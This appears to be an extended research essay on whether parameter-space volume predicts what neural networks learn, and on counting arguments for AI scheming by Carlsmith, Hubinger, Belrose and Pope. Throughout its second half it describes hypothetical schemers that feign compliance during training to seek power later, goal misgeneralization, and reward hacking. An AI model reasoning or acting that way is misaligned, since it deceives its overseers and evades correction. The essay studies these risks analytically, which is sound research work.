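Guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets. Labels chosen at random from ten classes would all be correct for 600 images with a probability of 10^(−600). Physicists have methods for estimating volumes this small, and two groups have applied them to neural networks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used molecular simulation, treating the network's parameters as particle positions. On four tasks, they estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter space, for each combination of training loss and test performance. They kept the weights within fixed bounds so that the total volume was finite. Among networks with low training loss, those in the highest-entropy states generally performed better on test data than networks trained by SGD and similar methods.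 Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the advantage is larger in narrow networks. In one task, it disappeared at a width of 1,000.

Training can do much worse than random sampling in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds that volume favours generalizing solutions even more strongly in this case, but gradient-based optimizers can get trapped in solutions that don't generalize.

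Pakman and colleagues studied convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few random weights, which leads to a new pair (A′, Q′), and accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).
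3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f greater than 1, which discourages further visits.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is very close to 1.

The walk at first visits common pairs more often, which raises their estimates until it no longer visits them more than other pairs. The estimates then have the right ratios to one another. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged states, and the longest run took 645 hours.

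Each cell of the table gives the test accuracies, in percent, of a base network, a deeper one and a wider one, in that order. The values for random sampling are the test accuracies at which g is largest when there are no training errors. Because g falls off steeply on both sides of this maximum, nearly every random solution would have a test accuracy close to the value listed.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
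|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 29.5 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 55.2 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 46.2 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 70.5 / 68.7 | 83.2 / 78.8 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 80.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 32.4 / 33.4 | 58.8 / 53.6 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 49.9 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 61.5 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 69.4 / 67.6 / 76.9 |
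| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 72.4 / 79.8 |

Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than random sampling by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Both gradient methods were more accurate than random sampling in every case. Their advantage grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons, though accuracy also varied by several points between training runs.

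The gap in percentage points can make the trend look stronger than it is, because it has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. If the true labels were drawn from the prior, no method could on average make fewer than half as many errors as a posterior sample. With 600 MNIST images, gradient descent made slightly fewer than half as many errors as random solutions for two of the three networks, which suggests that a uniform prior over binary weights doesn't suit this task well.

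Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of data explains the earlier disagreement, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used more. Mingard and colleagues' results for 1,000 to 20,000 images fit this trend. But Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment used only 250 training images, and with 300 images, random sampling in binary networks was still 8 to 17 points behind full-batch gradient descent. Data size alone therefore can't explain the disagreement, and network width and weight type may matter too. Binary weights could disadvantage random sampling, since typical solutions of the binary perceptron generalize less well than those in the dense regions that algorithms find.

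### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose study the region around a trained network in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They move the network's weights in random directions and measure how far they can go before the outputs change by an average of 0.01 in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between predicted probabilities. The local volume is the probability that a random initialization falls within these limits.

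In high dimensions, the region being measured extends much farther in a few directions than in the rest, and those few contribute most of its volume, so an estimate from randomly sampled directions is nearly always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. That corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the estimate is still much too low or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initialization distribution. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

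Comparing local volumes between networks is more informative than looking at their absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on some held-out images. The network still fitted the training data, but it generalized worse than an ordinary network and had a smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, the total volume of a kind of solution also depends on how many separate regions contain such solutions, as the isolated solutions of the binary perceptron show.

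Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. Gradient descent with suitable random noise would eventually do so, but it would take unrealistically long for deep networks. Ordinary training also produces the wrong distribution close to a minimum. Suppose the loss L has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, the prior is flat, and the posterior density is proportional to e^(−L). The posterior is then twice as wide in the flatter direction. Gradient flow from a round Gaussian start shrinks the two widths by factors of e^(−t) and e^(−4t), so at t = 2 the distribution is about 400 times as wide in the flatter direction, and the ratio keeps growing. Noise of equal strength in every direction would restore the posterior's proportions, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions.

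They find a weaker claim more plausible: the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the basin around it. If the basin consists of all starting points that flow to the region, and the starting point is drawn from the prior, the claim is true of gradient flow by definition. It explains good generalization only if the basins of good solutions are large, which depends on the training dynamics. In matrix factorization, for example, initial weights of different sizes can lead to solutions of different rank. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would test the claim directly.

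### What a hundred test labels reveal about rare functions

Mingard and colleagues' experiment gives good evidence that if a labelling is common among the posterior samples, making up a tenth of them for example, training will often produce it too, at least with correct labels and plenty of data.

The experiment provides much less information about rare labellings. If a labelling never appears in a million training runs, we can be 95% confident only that its probability under training is below about three in a million. Its posterior probability could be 10^(−30) while training reaches it once in ten million runs, and the experiment would not detect the difference. The less common labellings already show some sign of a mismatch. In the main experiment, 2.3% of the training runs ended at labellings that never appeared in the posterior samples, but only 0.04% of the posterior samples had labellings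 that training never reached.

Small differences between the two methods also compound over larger test sets. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to the product of the probabilities of each image's label. If one method gave a labelling twice the probability that the other did on every set of 100 images, the two would differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, on 10,000 images. The methods can therefore agree well on individual images while disagreeing enormously about how probable a complete function is. Similarly, the large-margin networks of Bernstein and colleagues are typical in their labels but extremely rare as complete functions.

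A small test set can also miss a behaviour. If a network does something unusual on one input in 10,000, a random test set of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing such an input. Without one, networks with and without the behaviour can count as the same function, so the experiment can't show whether training produces the behaviour more or less often than random sampling does.

Even networks that perform equally well on the whole task can respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a variant of Adam, after both had learned modular arithmetic. When both then memorized new, noisy data, the volume-sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW-trained networks fell to about 75%. The volume-sampled networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank,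 both before and after training on the noisy data.

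## The argument that most goals fitting the training data are unwanted ones

Two networks that fit the same training data can behave differently on other inputs, and if they pursue goals, those goals can differ too. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of finding the coin. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, discusses such failures as goal misgeneralization. The reward may be exactly what the developers intended, but the model pursues something that only correlated with it during training.

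A more capable model could score well for a different reason. Suppose its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and it understands that training will change this goal if it performs badly. It can serve the goal best by doing what its developers reward until it has more freedom. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it understands its training and seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. Behavioural tests may not reveal a schemer, because it has a reason to pass them.

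Much of the case for expecting schemers is a counting argument, which has the form "more of the models that fit the data are of this kind, so training will probably produce a model of this kind."

### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model that would score well if the reward were for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the period over which training rewards the model. One has exactly that goal. Another has a goal that closely tracks it, such as collecting round gold things, and a third aims at the reward itself. The argument then runs:

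1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. So more of the high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The condition in the second premise may fail. Carlsmith points out that training keeps adjusting a model even while it performs well, so scheming might not protect the model's goal.

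The step from 3 to 4 turns a share of the models into a probability. Suppose N_S schemers and N_O other models fit the data, and training ends at an average schemer with probability p_S and at an average other model with probability p_O. The odds of getting a schemer are then

(N_S/N_O) × (p_S/p_O).

The strict counting argument uses only the first ratio, which means setting the second to 1. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation. His made-up example has 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidate goals, a preference for non-schemers worth 100 steps cancels this ratio. A large training run may take more than a million steps. Ignoring selection in this way would also imply that nobody can build a car, since most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

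Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. He still thinks the number of goals that could lead to scheming makes it more plausible than an arbitrary story, such as a model that plays along because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises.

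### Weighting models by simplicity

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives simpler models more weight. He assumes that training is so varied that every remaining candidate fully understands what its developers want. The candidates differ in why they do what the developers want, which he illustrates with three people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Luther studies the text and does what it commands, and Pascal obeys because he fears punishment, whatever else he cares about. A model can be like Jesus in only one way, like Luther in several, and like Pascal in a huge number of ways.

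Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. He assumes the first two are the same for every candidate, so only the length of the goal's description matters. Under a simplicity prior, a program of ℓ bits has weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). If the intended goal takes 60 bits to specify and the simplest long-term goal takes 20, the schemer gets 2^40, or about a trillion, times as much weight. This advantage grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

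The simplicity prior is also a way of counting programs. A specification that fixes ℓ bits of an n-bit program leaves n − ℓ bits free, so 2^(n−ℓ) programs satisfy it, which is a share of 2^(−ℓ) of all n-bit programs. Shorter specifications are satisfied by more programs because they leave more bits free.

Schemers need extra computation because they have to work out each time that complying with training serves their goal. Hubinger thinks a preference for fast programs would work against them, but he doubts that competitive training will favor fast programs much, because the smallest networks that fit the data exactly tend to generalize badly. He doesn't know how large the overall advantage of schemers is, and mentions both 10 bits and 10,000 bits as possibilities.

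Carlsmith expects the simplicity advantage to be very small, and guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs it. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer needs these concepts anyway to understand its training, so making one of them the goal requires extra parameters only to specify which one. Even with 2^50 concepts to choose from, specifying one takes only about 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each.

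Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, then 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. But under a prior proportional to 2^(−ℓ), 50 bits correspond to a factor of about 10^15 in probability. We can't settle the question with this estimate until we know which explanation describes training better.

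Carlsmith also notes that if training preferred simplicity so strongly that it always found the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be maximizing hydrogen, a model trained only to collect coins could end up wanting to maximize hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions.

### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to overfitting, where it leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

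Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Real networks generalize on this task, but if every function that fits the training problems were equally likely, each new answer would be right with probability 1/19,999. The chance of getting at least half the new problems right would then be about (4/19,999)^50,000,000, or roughly 10^(−185,000,000).

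Networks can represent functions that generalize badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them either. Adding a reward for errors on held-out data, as Scherlis and Belrose did, can produce such functions. In an example that Belrose and Pope cite, networks trained this way had test accuracies below 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

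Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that such arguments count functions when they should count parameter settings. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, so the relevant question is how much of parameter space leads to scheming. The choice makes a large difference on MNIST, where guess and check found solutions far more accurate than the 10% expected if all functions had equal weight. The overfitting parallel therefore refutes arguments that count functions but not those that count parameter settings.

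Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that he had never meant to count functions, and agreed that doing so is unsound. He pointed out that a simple rule can be written as a program in many ways, for instance by adding comments that do nothing. In the addition example, a lookup table for the 992 training sums needs about 14,000 bits. If a program that adds needs 1,000 bits, then among programs of a fixed length, those that add outnumber those that store the table by a factor of around 2^13,000. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalize.

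Critics answered that this doesn't rescue the argument about schemers. The claim that there is only one model like Jesus makes no sense for parameter settings, since many of them compute the same function. Whether more parameter settings lead to scheming than to the intended goal is also an empirical question, and nobody has measured it. When Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks as the prior, Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of argument, but said it is hard to connect such a prior to a property like deception.

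### Whether equal probabilities are a sound default

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, they cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

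The same problem arises with models. If all the goals in Carlsmith's example are equally likely, a schemer is almost certain, but if his four kinds of model are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is one in four. Carlsmith makes a similar point about predicting where Bob will eat. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if we don't know which cuisine Bob prefers, it isn't clear whether to spread our probability evenly over restaurants or over cuisines.

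The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope argue that this wouldn't save the counting argument, because an AI's goals are a way for people to summarize its behaviour and don't explain it. They also think training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents could vary freely, since keeping a system general enough to serve any goal is inefficient. Belrose later explained that this is a fallback argument, and that rejecting the principle of indifference is enough to defeat the counting argument.

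Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting indifference doesn't by itself support such a low number, because it leaves p_S/p_O unknown. A low probability requires evidence that training disfavours schemers. As evidence, they briefly argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. The general success of networks on test data is weaker evidence, since a schemer would also do well on that data.

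Carlsmith defends the hazy version as reasoning from ignorance of what training favours. Suppose we are guessing what Bob ate, and his city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting options can therefore mislead us about Bob, but we still have little reason to doubt that he ate Chinese food. Similarly, we learn little about schemers from the fact that networks don't overfit, unless the same training bias rules out both schemers and overfitting. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than the count.

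He also asks how else we should reason about a murder in a town of 1,000 people, where it seems natural to spread suspicion widely. Belrose replies that a detective should look for evidence that distinguishes the suspects. Dividing the possibilities by person makes sense there because the aim is to convict the right individual, but goals have no comparably natural division.

### Later restatements and criticisms

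In the coin experiment, changing the coin's position in a few percent of training episodes was enough to fix the agent's behaviour. A vast number of wrong rules also fitted the new episodes, so their number was a poor guide to what the agent would learn. In a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that this fix needn't work on a model capable of scheming. Such a model can give the right answer in every new episode whatever its goal is, so more data don't rule out the unwanted goals. He accepts that the counting argument provides negligible evidence if we have other reasons to think scheming isn't feasible.

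In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges criticizes a broader version of the argument, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One passage he quotes considers all the minds that a million bits can describe, which gives any claim that at least one mind has a given property 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. That count supports only the claim that dangerous minds are possible. Gyges argues that calling an AI with human-friendly preferences "vanishingly unlikely" requires treating training as a random draw from these minds.

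He compares this to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise by chance. The creationist argument leaves out natural selection and the similarity between working proteins. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Likewise, developers train AI systems largely on human data and build on earlier systems. This is a good objection to arguments that treat an AI as a random draw from all possible minds. But Carlsmith's argument is only about models that score well in training, and a model trained on human data might still be a schemer.

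In a 2026 online exchange, a defender of the counting argument replied that almost any reasonable way of assigning probabilities gives human-friendly goals a tiny probability, unless it builds in very specific information. The critic objected that this only counts ways of assigning probabilities instead of counting goals. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, most DNA sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty.

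### Which versions need training to follow the count

We can treat a share as a probability only if we assume that training produces models in proportion to their weights in the count. This assumption has different implications in different versions of the argument.

| Version | Weights | Assumption about training |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Equal for every function that fits | All such functions are equally likely |
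| Strict | Equal for every goal or model that scores well | All such goals or models are equally likely |
| Simplicity | 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits | Shorter programs are more likely in this proportion |
| Parameter volume | Prior probability of the parameters | Training resembles sampling from the posterior |
| Hazy | None specified | Training doesn't strongly favour non-schemers |
| Possible minds | None needed | None, if the claim is only that dangerous minds exist |

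The parameter-volume version of the argument has the most direct experimental support, since trained networks resemble posterior samples. Hubinger cites this similarity as evidence for low path dependence, meaning that the final model depends little on the course of training. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and his simplicity argument relies on it. But the experiments compared labels on small test sets and didn't measure how much parameter volume schemers occupy.

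The hazy version doesn't need exact proportionality. If there were 2^100 schemers for every other model, training would have to favour the average non-schemer by a factor of more than 9 × 2^100 to push the chance of a schemer below 10%. Although that factor is huge, biases of this size do occur, such as the bias of many algorithms against isolated solutions in large binary perceptrons.

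## What training dynamics do to counting arguments about goals

The parameter-volume version of the counting argument treats a goal's share of the posterior as the probability that training produces it. To see how much depends on this step, we can write

P(goal) = V × r.

Here V is the goal's posterior volume, the share of guess-and-check solutions that would have the goal. The reachability factor r is the probability that training produces the goal, divided by V. If training samples from the posterior, r is 1 for every goal. The training probabilities and the volumes each add up to 1 across all goals, so the average of r, weighted by volume, is always 1. If training reaches some goals more often than guess and check does, it must therefore reach others less often.

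Suppose schemers have 1,000 times as much volume as all the other models that fit the training data. The odds of a schemer then depend only on how reachable the other models are compared with schemers:

| Reachability of other models relative to schemers | Odds of a schemer | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
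| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

Reversing a 1,000-to-1 count thus takes more than a 1,000-fold difference in reachability. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, the smaller of the two figures Hubinger mentioned for the schemers' possible advantage. For the larger figure, 10,000 bits, the difference would have to exceed a factor of 10^3,010.

### Reachability can change while volume stays the same

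In some small models we know both quantities at least roughly, and r is often far from 1. In large binary perceptrons, for example, r is almost zero for the isolated solutions that make up nearly all the volume, at least for stable algorithms that reliably solve the problem.

The learning rate alone can change r, because gradient descent can't stay at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, however much volume surrounds it. The scale of the starting weights can change r too. Peleg and Hein made SGD much more accurate by rescaling them, although rescaling doesn't affect the labels that guess and check produces. r can also depend on the path training takes. When a single ReLU neuron is learning, an example that contributes to the gradient only early on still affects the final weights.

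The best evidence that r stays close to 1 comes from Mingard and colleagues, who found that the two probabilities of a frequent labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If training were a tenth as likely to reach schemers as their volume suggests, and ten times as likely to reach other models, a 1,000-to-1 count in favour of schemers would still leave odds of 10 to 1. But those labellings covered only 100 images. A goal affects far more situations, and small differences compound across them, so the experiment doesn't show whether r is close to 1 for goals.

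### Why an unknown factor doesn't support the opposite conclusion

Nobody has measured r for schemers, so we don't know whether training favours or disfavours them relative to their volume. Suppose we think it equally likely that other models are a million times more reachable than schemers or a million times less. If schemers outnumber other models 1,000 to 1, the chance of getting a schemer is 0.1% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. The average is about 50%.

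A smoother version gives a similar result. If the base-10 logarithm of the difference in reachability follows a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a schemer is about 83% for a standard deviation of 3 and 54% for a standard deviation of 30. More uncertainty moves the probability towards 50% but never below it. To conclude that schemers are unlikely, we need evidence about the direction of the bias.

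Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think neural networks are biased against scheming. One is the networks' preference for functions that change slowly. The other is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming involves. Such a bias may already be present in randomly initialized networks, in which case it might lower the schemers' volume instead of their reachability. It would count against schemers either way. But if schemers outnumber non-schemers 1,000 to 1, the bias would have to favor non-schemers by a factor of about a million to support Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less, and neither argument includes an estimate of the bias's size.

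The 50% figure comes from dividing the models into two groups. If we instead use Carlsmith's four kinds of model, each with its own highly uncertain reachability, the chance of a schemer approaches 25%.

To undermine the count, the uncertainty also has to affect schemers as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals and one other goal, all with equal volume, and reachability varies independently from goal to goal. However large the variation, we have no reason to expect training to favor any particular goal, so the chance of a schemer is still 1,000 in 1,001. Carlsmith's restaurant example is similar, in that the number of Chinese restaurants matters less if Bob might prefer Mexican food in general. Training dynamics could therefore undermine the count if they affect all schemers in the same way, for instance because schemers all need extra reasoning, or because a model can't scheme until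 it understands its training.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. When it is low, we can reason about the result in terms of priors and updates, but when it is high, we have to follow the order in which the network learns things, because a feature learned early can remove the need for a different one later. Hebbar and Hubinger note that it would then be almost impossible to design training to follow a chosen prior, because solutions would differ so much in "findability".

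In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives evidence both for and against the view that what a network learns depends on the path training takes. Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalized very differently after further training on the same data. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, can succeed or fail depending on the random seed. As evidence against path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network eventually finds the exact algorithm whatever it learned before, and the match between trained networks and posterior samples.

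In the discussion of Hebbar and Hubinger's post, a commenter described training a two-layer ReLU network on a toy classification problem with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights for about 100 steps, then removing the penalty. For at least 5,000 further steps, the network's decision boundary remained different from that of a network trained without the penalty. The commenter also pointed out that even if all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same result, a simple early intervention might supply the 50 bits of selection needed to reach another. A sceptic of path dependence agreed that this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, since the path makes no difference in ordinary runs. Either way, the reachability factor in the counting argument depends on the whole training procedure, including any interventions, so a goal that almost never arises from random starts could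 be common under a procedure designed to produce it.

Path dependence may also vary with what we measure. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks and finds that networks can learn the same features by both routes but encode them differently. Low path dependence is particularly hard to show, because the models would have to agree on nearly all inputs, not just on a test set.

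Low path dependence and posterior sampling can each occur without the other, although Hubinger treats evidence for one as evidence for the other. In linear regression, for example, training runs that start at zero all end at the posterior average, which is not a typical sample. Runs that start from random draws from the prior do sample the posterior, so they end at different points.

Under a simplicity prior, one 20-bit goal has the same weight as about a million 40-bit goals. If these were the only candidates, sampling would return the 20-bit goal about half the time. A procedure that always converged to the simplest solution would return it every time, and adding more 40-bit goals wouldn't change that. The counting argument therefore depends on training resembling sampling. Consistent results across runs don't establish that it does.

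The count would matter in another way if trained networks behaved like a majority vote of the posterior, as the large-margin networks of Bernstein and colleagues roughly did when classifying digits. Schemers with unrelated goals would vote for different actions once they had more freedom, so many of their plans would cancel out. But gaining power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so their votes for that might not cancel out. This is speculation, since nobody has tested whether large models behave like such a vote.

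### The case that dynamics are a small correction

Scherlis and Belrose propose that the architecture gives simple functions a large share of parameter space, while the optimizer lowers the loss. Volume then predicts the outcome well as long as the optimizer reaches low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume, even if it doesn't sample exactly from the posterior.

If the volume hypothesis is right, a count by volume is a good guide to what training produces. That count might still favour non-schemers, because nobody has measured how much volume each kind of model has. Belrose can therefore consistently reject the counting argument for scheming while defending a version of the volume hypothesis.

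Scherlis and Belrose also allow r to depend on the optimizer. They suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions, which might explain why these methods often generalize worse than SGD. Developers commonly train large language models with Adam or its variants, so a volume measured under the initialization distribution could overstate how simple those models' learned goals are.

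Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could favor a goal. A simpler goal may contribute to reward by freeing parameters for other uses, or training may select for simplicity in addition to reward. As a possible sign of such additional criteria, he mentions networks whose test error falls long after their training error has reached zero. He compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences. He would predict the buyer's choice mainly from price and, by analogy, the outcome of training mainly from reward.

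If simplicity is an extra criterion, we also have to avoid counting it twice. Shorter specifications leave more parameters free, so simple goals may already have a larger V. Including the same preference in r would turn a 40-bit advantage into an 80-bit one. Only a preference for simplicity that goes beyond volume belongs in r. Gradient descent shows such a preference in matrix factorization. Wide factorizations of fixed depth have no low-rank bias under a Gaussian prior, but gradient descent from a small initialization raises the rank one step at a time.

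### The case that training preserves an early unwanted goal

Path dependence could also make schemers more likely than their volume suggests. In his analysis of high path dependence, Hubinger sets aside simplicity and speed and asks how much each step along a path improves performance. He assumes that a model first learns proxies, which are goals that merely correlate with what its developers want. An agent might learn to pursue whatever its imperfect internal coin detector recognizes, for instance. He then compares three ways in which such a model could come to perform perfectly:

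- Training could perfect the proxies before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger considers this very unlikely for a complex goal, because each improvement to a proxy helps less than the last, and at some point learning more about the world helps more.
- Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its developers want. This seems easier, but a slightly wrong pointer still causes errors. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother, which fails if it sees a human first.
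- Training could turn a proxy into a long-term goal, such as getting coins forever. A model that understands its training would then work out for itself that it should comply for now. Hubinger argues that this change is small and immediately brings the model's performance up to the level of its understanding.

In the last case, the proxy no longer affects performance, because a schemer does equally well in training whether its goal is coins or stamps. Gradient descent then exerts no pressure to correct the goal, which Hubinger describes as crystallized. His best guess is that training produces schemers by default under both high and low path dependence.

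This path leads to different goals from those the counting argument considers. Most possible long-term goals are unrelated to the training task, but a goal that grows out of an early proxy is related to it. The number of possible goals still matters somewhat. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument and thinks it rests on a version of the counting argument, because it assumes that training will naturally arrive at a sufficiently ambitious long-term goal at some point. He also notes that arguments about paths might be irrelevant if training in effect compares finished models of different kinds directly.

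The weakest part of Hubinger's argument is its assumption about which changes are easy for gradient descent to make. Nobody has measured whether extending a proxy into a long-term goal takes fewer or smaller changes than improving a pointer. He also says the order of events depends on the task. A model that only predicts text has a simple objective, which it might learn perfectly before it has any reason to scheme, while learning to maximize human approval is probably harder.

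High path dependence could also preserve a good goal. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a model that answers questions honestly while it is still simple enough to inspect. If early properties tend to last, the model may stay honest as it becomes more capable. Hubinger recommends examining and correcting proxies early in training, before the model has a reason to hide them. He expects later correction to be harder, because training a schemer on examples of its own deception could make it more cautious.

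A schemer's goal might also fade. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except get reward. Its other tendencies could then fade from lack of use, leaving a model whose goal is reward itself. Hubinger's argument also starts from the fact that the long-term goal makes no difference to behaviour in training, but it concludes that the goal survives. The outcome depends on what training does to parts of a network that don't affect the loss. Gradient descent leaves them unchanged unless there is a penalty on the weights, which gradually removes them.

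### From fixed data to pretraining and reinforcement learning

The results on small models show that r can be extremely large or small and can depend on the initialization, the step size and the path. They don't show its direction for goals, and the direction varies even for ordinary generalization. In wide matrix factorizations, gradient descent from a small initialization generalizes better than guess and check. In grokking, gradient-based optimizers can get stuck in solutions that generalize badly, even though better solutions occupy far more volume.

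The small models also learn functions from a fixed dataset, so the set of solutions is fixed before training begins. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text that people have already written, then train it with reinforcement learning, where it acts or writes responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. During reinforcement learning, the training data depend on what the model does, so two models with different habits learn from different examples. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

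A static description can still cover part of the second stage. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model amounts to Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response its pretrained probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This posterior is over responses, not parameters, and its prior comes from pretraining instead of random weights.

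However, training may not reach this optimum. Suppose a response that exploits a flaw in the scoring has a pretrained probability of one in a million and earns 1 more unit of reward than any alternative. With β = 0.05, the extra reward multiplies its relative probability by e^20, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy exploits the flaw with odds of about 485 to 1. But if the model gives 100,000 responses in training, there is a 90% chance that none of them exploits the flaw, and training can't directly reinforce a response that the model never gives.

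*The behavioral selection model* reports that the outcome of reinforcement learning probably depends in practice on what the model happened to explore as well as on the reward. Many current models seem not to learn some kinds of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them during training. A model might also try an exploit early on, get caught a few times, and never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

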